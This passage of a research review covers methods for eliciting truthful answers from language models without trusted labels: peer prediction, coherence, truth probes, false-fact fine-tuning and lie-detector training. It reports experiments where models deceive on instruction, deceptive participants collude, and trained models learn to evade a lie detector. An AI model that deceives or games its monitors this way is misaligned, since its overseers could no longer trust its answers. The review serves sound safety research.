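The guarantee is useful only if the true answers are unsurprising to the model, and it requires correct labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining can replace these labels, but they offer only a heuristic argument.

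Qiu and colleagues also have some evidence that coherence can catch deliberate falsehood. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard math problems and for wrong but convincing ones, and had a model with only 0.6 billion weights judge both. When the model judged solutions one at a time, it rated the deceptive ones as more probable. But across a group of related problems, the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive solutions did. Qiu and colleagues argue that a lie has to avoid many true statements, which makes it stand out among related material. This may well hold for lies invented for one occasion, but a popular misconception may not stand out, because it has had years to spread into the related material.

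In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues found that more coherence can lower accuracy. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 math problems, each time in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. They recommend stopping early, which requires some way to measure accuracy.

The best evidence against the worry about misconceptions comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions Lin and colleagues chose because people get them wrong. Internal coherence maximization came within about a point of training on correct labels there, so it can favor the truth over a popular error. But many writers have corrected these errors, and the questions had been public for years before Llama 3.1 came out. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the model's pretraining data included the questions. The result is little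 evidence that the method would work on an error that almost nobody has written about.

Wen and colleagues would still have people write the principles that the labels are meant to reflect and check that the model interprets them as intended. For a shared misconception, that check has to rely on something other than shared opinion, such as a program's output. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a method can fail unnoticed until it has done damage.

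## Can answers be rewarded for predicting other answers?

Peer prediction rewards each respondent for how much their answer helps predict what other respondents will say, without needing to know the correct answer. The coherence methods in the previous section look for answers from one model that predict each other, whereas peer prediction compares answers from several respondents. In experiments, it distinguished honest models from deceptive ones even when the scoring model was over 100 times smaller than the models it scored. It offers much less protection against mistakes that the respondents sincerely share.

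### Paying raters when nobody can check them

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will do what the designer wants. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) studies how to get honest reviews of products and sellers. Paying raters for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because a customer who has a bad experience with a popular seller still expects the next customer to have a good one, and so expects to earn more by reporting a good experience.

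In their example, half of all products are high quality and half are low quality. Customers have a good experience with 85% of the high-quality products and 45% of the low-quality ones. By Bayes's rule, if one customer has a bad experience, the next customer of the same product has a 54% chance of a good one. If the first customer has a good experience, the chance is 71%.

Miller and colleagues' method converts each report into one of these forecasts. The customer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next customer's actual report. For a customer who had a bad experience, the expected scores are

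$$\text{honest: } 0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 \approx -0.69, \qquad \text{false: } 0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 \approx -0.75.$$

Honesty scores higher because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches the real probabilities. The organizer can add a fixed payment so that nobody loses money by taking part. The calculation assumes that the next customer is honest, so it shows only that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only liar.

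### What an informative answer earns

Later versions pay for the improvement in a forecast. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, use three roles. An expert forecasts the answer of one respondent, the target, before and after seeing the answer of another, the source. In its simplest form, the source's reward is

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) \;-\; \log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

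Suppose two reviewers check code, half of the snippets are faulty, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of snippets. The expert therefore gives the target's verdict a probability of 50% at first, and then 68% to whichever verdict the source gave. The source earns $\log_2(0.68/0.5) = 0.444$ bits when the two verdicts match and $\log_2(0.32/0.5) = -0.644$ bits when they don't. If the target is honest, the source's average reward depends on its own behavior as follows:

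| What the source reports | Chance of a match | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest verdict | 68% | 0.096 bits |
| The result of a coin toss | 50% | −0.100 bits |
| "Faulty" every time | 50% | −0.100 bits |
| The opposite of its verdict | 32% | −0.296 bits |

The method also rewards competence. A source that is right 90% of the time would match the target on 74% of snippets and receive an average reward of 0.173 bits, provided the expert's predictions accounted for the source's accuracy.

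*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why this works in general. An honest respondent's average reward is the mutual information between the two answers, which is the number of bits that one carries about the other. Changing an answer without learning anything new cannot increase this number, so respondents can't gain by guessing, lying or leaving out details.

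### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the respondents and the expert share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Otherwise a respondent may expect the expert to draw the wrong conclusion from an honest answer. The respondents' information must also be related, because knowledge that has no bearing on anyone else's answer earns no reward. The expert must also forecast well enough to use the answers it reads.

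A source that knows too much about the target causes a different problem. Miller and colleagues discuss an employee who has an opinion about a project and some idea of what the boss thinks. No scoring rule can then recover the employee's own opinion, and the employee will at least partly say what the boss is likely to say. This is a human version of the evaluation simulator. Language models have read a great deal of what other people think. If a model can predict its peers better than the expert can, it may get a higher reward by imitating them.

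Reviewers can earn even more by coordinating on false answers. If both code reviewers call everything faulty and the expert keeps using the 68% forecast, each always earns 0.444 bits, more than four times the reward for honesty. Schoenebeck and Yu note that the original mechanism has this weakness and that people in an online experiment exploited it. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes the first test of peer prediction, a 2014 experiment with paid online workers. Participants told the truth more often with no incentive to do so than under peer prediction, which encouraged them to coordinate on false reports. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so payment might help more on difficult questions.

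An expert that learns how the reviewers behave removes this bonus. If both reviewers always say "faulty", the expert's forecast is 100% before and after seeing the source's answer, so the reward is zero. But if both reverse every verdict, the expert learns that one "faulty" predicts another, and they earn the same 0.096 bits as honest reviewers. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the organizer doesn't know the prior, no mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium can always reward it more than this kind of consistent relabeling. Reversing every verdict takes as much work as being honest, so reviewers have little reason to do it.

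### Training a language model with a tiny expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the same three roles with language models. Several participant models answer a question, and each takes a turn as source and as target. The source's score for its answer $A_s$ is

$$S_s \;=\; \sum_t \sum_j \Big[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\Big],$$

where $t$ runs over the targets and $j$ over the experts. To calculate the first term, the researchers show a small model three earlier questions with the answers that the source and target gave, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They then measure the probability that the small model gives to the target's exact answer, including its reasoning. The second term comes from a similar prompt without the source's answers.

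For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the damage without any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 on 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million weights and no special training for the task. They collected 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring in each pair, and used DPO to train the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answers.

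The model regained most of its lost accuracy on questions held back from training. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than having a model with 7 billion weights grade the answers directly. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so it seems to have restored answers the model could give before it was damaged. That is useful after malicious fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that the method can correct errors learned in pretraining.

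### Why a weaker expert can work better

In other experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. They prompted copies of the same model to give either honest answers or false but convincing ones. Experts had 0.135 to 7 billion weights, and participants had 2 to 27 billion. For comparison, a language-model judge graded each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades identified honesty less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

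Qiu and colleagues explain this with a jury analogy. A juror who could solve the case alone gains little from an informant, so it makes little difference whether the informant is honest or lying. It matters much more when the juror can't solve the case and has to rely on the informant. The same trend appeared with a model from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study of hurried reviewers that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

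The trend is not completely regular. An expert with 0.36 billion weights scored the honest version of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model above the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions, but a Qwen expert with 3 billion weights did so on only 44.3%, which is below chance.

The theory does not fully cover these experiments either. Since real models don't share a prior, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

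$$\frac{16V}{\epsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{V}{\epsilon} + \frac{K}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly one answer can predict another and one on how much the priors differ. $K$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most anyone could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With both limits equal to 1 (so $V = 2$), four possible answers, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. These small groups succeeded, and adding participants or experts improved the results, but the theorem does not guarantee success with so few. The bound may be much larger than necessary.

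The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-weight expert, the method penalized a single deceiver but rewarded deception when two or three were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-weight expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work.

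### A false belief that every respondent holds

In the theorems, an honest respondent reports their own answer, whether or not it is true. A model that reports a misconception it believes is therefore honest, and the theorems give it no reason to change its answer.

Training could make the misconception more common. Suppose three of four models approve a snippet that fails on empty lists, and the fourth correctly rejects it. The expert starts at 50% and moves to 68% after reading an answer, as before. Each wrong answer matches two of the other three and scores an average of $(2 \times 0.444 - 0.644)/3 \approx 0.08$ bits. The right answer matches none and scores −0.644 bits. DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would then train the model to approve the faulty snippet.

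Qiu and colleagues argue that the truth might still win because someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess the mistake others will make, while those who make the mistake can't predict the right answer. Their slides on the research illustrate this with a question from the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, in which a circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3. Most people say the small circle turns three times in one trip around, which was also the answer in the test's key, but the correct number is four. A person who knows this can predict that others will say three.

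*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) uses this asymmetry by asking respondents to predict the group's answers as well as give their own. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicts. Suppose 70 of 100 people say "three" and expect 5% of the group to say "four". The other 30 say "four" and, because they recognize the trap, expect only 40% to agree. The average prediction for "four" is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 40 = 15.5\%$, but its actual share is 30%, so the minority answer scores well.

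Qiu and colleagues' participants do not predict the group's answers, so the expert has to infer from a correct explanation of "four" that others will say "three". A very small model might just predict "four" again. A longer answer that also described the common mistake would help, but the experiments do not show that models learn to write such answers.

Both methods also need somebody to know the truth. If all 100 people had learned "three" from the same textbook, they would all give that answer and predict it for everyone else. Their reports would be the same if "three" were correct.

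Qiu and colleagues did not test peer prediction on a false belief shared by all participants. Their closest experiments tested whether the method only rewards similarity to the majority. They mixed models from different families, and in some tests they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Peer prediction still worked, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. But the deceptive participants made up falsehoods on request. Models that learned a misconception from the same text would probably agree with each other more closely, in both reasoning and answers.

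Higher scores didn't always go with higher accuracy. Across mathematics topics, the average score for answers had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, but the correlation was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because models' priors differ less in science and mathematics. Shared misconceptions might also contribute, since they are more likely in general knowledge than in mathematics, but the experiments can't separate the two explanations. On individual answers, peer prediction had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness using the best expert and −0.16 using a 7-billion-weight expert, while a judge of that size reached 0.24. Detecting mistakes evidently requires different experts from detecting lies.

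The researchers' main remedy for differing priors is a larger and more diverse group. They also suggest this as a defense against collusion and concealed knowledge, though in their slides they call those two uses "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Diversity may also be hard to achieve, because models from different companies often share errors. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses judges built on different base models and rewards them for the mutual information between their reports, which helps only to the extent that those models learned different mistakes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has models answer in turn and gives more weight in training to answers that make the group's final answer more likely. If the final answer contains the shared mistake, training reinforces the answers that led to it.

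Checking some answers against the truth may be a better use of effort than peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) covers settings such as students grading each other's work, where a teaching assistant can grade a few assignments. Their simpler scheme sometimes rewards a student for agreeing with the assistant and otherwise gives a fixed reward. They prove that it gives stronger incentives for honesty than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms, while using fewer of the assistant's grades. Students also lose reward for a mistake they share, unless the assistant makes it too.

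## Does a model trained on wrong labels still hold the right answer?

A model trained on wrong labels often still holds the right answer. In several experiments, fine-tuning changed a model's answers while a probe could still recover the right ones from its internal activity. But when the training text presented a plausible falsehood as part of a consistent story, the model treated it much like its other knowledge. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because a badly fitted probe can make retained knowledge look lost.

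### Changed answers or changed knowledge

If a model fine-tuned on the reviewer's labels marks every snippet that fails on an empty list as correct, it may still detect the failure but output the reviewer's verdict, or it may no longer represent the fault at all.

A probe could show whether the model still detects the fault. If it does, its internal activity should differ in some regular way between code that fails on empty lists and similar code that doesn't. A probe can learn that difference, and the developer can then recover the right answers. If the model no longer represents the fault, no probe, prompt or filter can bring it out, and the developer needs new evidence, such as trusted labels or the result of running the code. In intermediate cases, the model has lost the conclusion but retains enough programming knowledge to work it out again.

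A powerful probe could learn to find bugs itself from the model's representation of the code, so its success might not show that the model had identified them. Researchers therefore usually fit linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the model's activity, and test them on different kinds of questions from those used for fitting.

### Models that err only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to make systematic errors. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each set. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrong when it contained the name Bob. Bob's errors followed simple rules. For example, he took the largest city in a region to be its capital, and he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

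Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on prompts with Alice, using her correct answers as labels, and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, as in the tests for measurement tampering. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

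The results use a version of the performance gap recovered. The bottom of the gap is the score of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels, and the top is the score of a probe fitted to correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes saw only Alice's easiest questions and had to judge Bob's hardest ones. The bottom was 0.53, the top 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so the share recovered was

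$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 76\%,$$

or 75% before rounding. The models had kept nearly all of the knowledge. A probe fitted to correct labels on Bob's own prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the wrong answer that the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of prompt the probes were trained on.

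Another experiment tested whether a detector could flag untrustworthy answers without any examples of Bob's errors. The detector learned only what the model's internal activity looks like on Alice's easy questions, and it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

However, the design makes the knowledge likely to survive. The same fine-tuning rewarded right answers whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, so the model had to keep the knowledge that the probes later found. Training only on the code reviewer's labels does not reward a model for keeping its knowledge of empty lists.

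### When a truth probe reads the expected answer

Alice's prompts have the ambiguity described earlier on questions that the evaluator gets right. The correct answer is also the one the model will give, so a probe may be reading either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this ambiguity can make knowledge appear to have vanished.

The experiments use a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

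With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies gets identical labels under either description. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two are always opposite. Suppose such a probe gives these scores to four conversations with rivals, where a higher score means that the bit is more likely to be 1:

| Conversation | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
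|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

There are four ways to pair a conversation whose bit is 1 with one whose bit is 0. The probe ranks only one pair correctly (conversation 2 above conversation 3), so its AUROC for the truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the same four comparisons count the other way, and its AUROC is 0.75. This holds for any scores:

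$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} \;=\; 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}.$$

A probe that reads the prescribed answer should therefore score far below 0.5, so such a score doesn't show that the model no longer holds the right answer.

In the main test, reinforcement learning had taught Gemma 2 9B to give every rival the wrong bit. At the last layer, a probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while a probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. At earlier layers, probes fitted only on allies also reached 1.000, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found about middle layers.

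This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe fitted on both groups was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it wasn't just reading a word in the prompt. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably.

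Refitting a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions about rivals. Probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had hidden the truth, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. A developer who refits a probe after fine-tuning could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. But a fixed probe isn't always better. A probe fitted on the game with a stated bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

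For the code reviewer, the 900 correctly labeled snippets correspond to the allies. Separating the two signals requires correctly labeled empty-list snippets. A developer could also train on those directly, so the probe is useful only if what it learns from a few known errors carries over to others. The best sign of this in Jayabahu's experiments is a probe fitted on two kinds of comparison question. It read the bit on two other kinds with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98, though all four kinds required the same calculation.

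### How far one truth direction reaches

A linear probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, like the one that separated true from false statements in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model. If one direction marked truth on every subject, a developer could find it with easy questions and use it on hard ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for such a direction in four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using statements about cities and arithmetic.

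In Llama 3.1, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, when sentences contained "not", the probes almost always ranked false ones above true ones. They judged sentences with and without "not" correctly only in the middle layers. The early probes had apparently learned a mixture of truth and whether a sentence was phrased negatively, which their high scores on ordinary sentences did not reveal.

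For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could read truth only from later layers. Probes also carried over less well as statements took more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions and could help probes carry over better to other factual questions.

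Checking whether code handles an empty list is more like doing arithmetic than recalling where Paris is. A probe that works on facts about cities could easily fail on code even if the model can detect the bug, so its failure would be weak evidence that training had erased the model's knowledge.

### When the falsehood replaces the fact

Even many wrong answers don't prove that a model has lost its knowledge. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's answers back to its training data, planted 20 consistent swaps in the answers to a set of factual questions. For example, half of the training questions whose answer was "piano" had "guitar" instead. The table shows how often models gave the right answer and how often they gave the planted wrong one on questions held back from training.

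| Model | Right answer, without the planted data | Right answer, with it | Planted answer, without | Planted answer, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 85.5% | 37.2% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 51.2% | 57.0% | 0.8% | 13.6% |

The smaller model gained from the half of the labels that were correct. The larger model could already answer most of the questions correctly, so it gained little from those labels, and it lost more than half of its right answers.

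Much of that loss may still be a change in what the model reports. If the model answers "guitar" for a pianist who wasn't in the training questions, it probably still connects that pianist with the piano and has learned to swap the two instruments. Jiao and colleagues didn't probe the models, so they can't confirm this.

Stronger evidence of changed knowledge comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimates of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The model stood by most of the false claims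 when another model argued against them.

Slocum and colleagues then applied a truth probe fitted on ordinary quiz questions. For most claims, the probe classified the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. This test alone is not enough, because a persuasive prompt had the same effect on the probe, and the prompted model often stopped asserting the claim when challenged.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear direction that could identify planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and fitted probes on these and 20 ordinary facts, holding out one subject for testing each time. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The model had no earlier knowledge of the later events, so the three misses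 about earlier events are the study's clearest sign that a false belief had replaced a true one.

The falsehoods that the probes did identify are harder to interpret. The probes may have partly responded to the style of the generated documents, so finding a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. However, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. It held both answers and gave one or the other depending on the question.

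### Bare answers and consistent stories

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same falsehoods to Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion weights. They chose 12 facts about current events that the model already knew and generated question-and-answer data asserting a false version of each. For one dataset, they instructed a model to assert the false version in its answers and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the answering model a description of a world where the false version was true. They removed these instructions and descriptions before training.

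Every fine-tuned model went on to assert the falsehood. To measure what was left of the original knowledge, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe and calculated

$$\text{surviving belief} \;=\; \frac{\text{average score of true statements} - \text{average score of false ones}}{\text{spread of scores on unrelated prompts}}.$$

A positive value means that the model still ranks the true version higher internally. Training on data based on a consistent world made the value negative for most models, while training on data from instructed answers lowered it less.

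This experiment suggests that wrong labels are more likely to change a model's knowledge when the labeler gives a coherent explanation for them than when the labeler gives none. This is a concern for a model trained on an expert's mistaken theory, because the expert can usually explain it.

However, the more strongly the model still believed the right answer after training, the more often it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts in the instructed dataset. In a related experiment on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. The researchers suspect that the conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true causes the misalignment, but the results are correlations. Two readouts also disagreed for the mathematics models.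 As the training answers became more wrong, the truth probe became less able to separate them from correct ones, unlike the multiple-choice probabilities mentioned earlier.

Training on false data may also blur a model's general distinction between true and false. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training two small Llama models on synthetic documents about three blatantly false claims. In the 8-billion-weight model, a probe initially gave plainly true statements an average probability of being true 0.88 higher than plainly false ones. This gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a false claim, even when the researcher refitted the probe. It didn't shrink after training on booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations, but it fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems, so a change of subject may account for some of the effect. The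 test used only 40 statements.

Related beliefs changed less consistently. After the 8-billion-weight model learned the false claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, its probability for that claim rose by 0.54 and its probability for related consequences by 0.16. For the other two claims, its probabilities for related statements hardly changed or moved slightly in the opposite direction. This model accepted each claim more fully than its consequences, so it still has knowledge that could expose the contradiction.

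Whether a readout finds the truth can also depend on the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about some 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its false fact in a special tag. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the model acted on it without mentioning the tag in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it makes more likely, to count words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, they almost disappeared for facts inside the tag, but less so for the same facts elsewhere in the prompt. The lens might be missing some other sign of disbelief, but if it isn't, testing a fine-tuned model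 on ordinary prompts won't show what it represents when a prompt resembles its training data.

### Models trained to withhold what they know

All of these researchers planted the errors themselves. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often made false statements about these topics but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently held at least some of the right answers.

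The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compared ways of getting truthful answers. Three worked best:

- having the model continue plain text instead of answering in its usual chat format
- putting 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt
- fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects

The best methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every falsehood. Asking a censored model to classify its own responses as true or false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model to do it. Linear probes fitted on unrelated data were similarly accurate and took less compute to run.

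The success of honesty training on unrelated subjects is encouraging for developers, because this training requires no correct labels on the topic the model gets wrong. But the test favors recovery, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which shows that the models still had the knowledge. It is less clear how well these methods would work on a question that a model always answers as its labeler would.

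### Training a model with a readout

Even if a probe finds the right answer, the developer still has to get the model to say it. Jayabahu's probe identified the truth perfectly in the Gemma model that deceived every rival. But when Jayabahu added the probe's truth direction to the model's activity, no more than 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful at any strength tested.

One alternative is to use the readout in training. The safest way is probably to run a probe on the original model before fine-tuning and use the result to correct or drop suspicious labels, much as Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter does with a weak labeler. The model being trained then can't influence the probe's output. *Features as Rewards (2026)* instead uses probes, which take little compute, as a source of reward for correcting or retracting hallucinated claims. However, a model rewarded by a probe can also raise its reward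 by finding false answers that the probe scores as true.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured this risk. They trained a detector on the activity of a Llama model and used it to help simulated raters who preferred lies they didn't notice. A truthful response was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, the average lie earns

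$$2(1-d) - d \;=\; 2 - 3d.$$

Lying therefore increases the model's reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. With a detector that catches 80%, the average reward for a lie is −0.4. But if the model finds a kind of lie that the detector catches only 10% of the time, it can get an average reward of 1.7 by telling that kind every time.

Some models learned to evade the detector. With a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own responses, more than 85% of responses were deceptive in the worst cases. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses and so explores less, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The detector always read the original model's activity, so the trained models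 evaded it through the wording of their responses. The models were small, had already had honesty training, and told lies that contradicted information in the prompt. A detector like this might not detect a misconception that the model holds.

Updating the probe during training may help. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* refitted its probes after every weight update so that the model couldn't exploit a fixed probe's blind spots. This raised honesty scores on the MASK benchmark without making the model less useful. After training, a newly fitted probe could still detect the target property about as well as before.

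Refitting doesn't solve aliasing, however. If all the labels used for refitting come from questions where the truth and the expected answer agree, each new probe has the same ambiguity as the last. The developer also needs a way to check the result. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a false fact without mentioning the tag. This reward was close to their main measure of belief, so they warn that the high scores afterward may not reflect what the model believes. They relied on the Jacobian lens as a separate check because it had played no part in the training.
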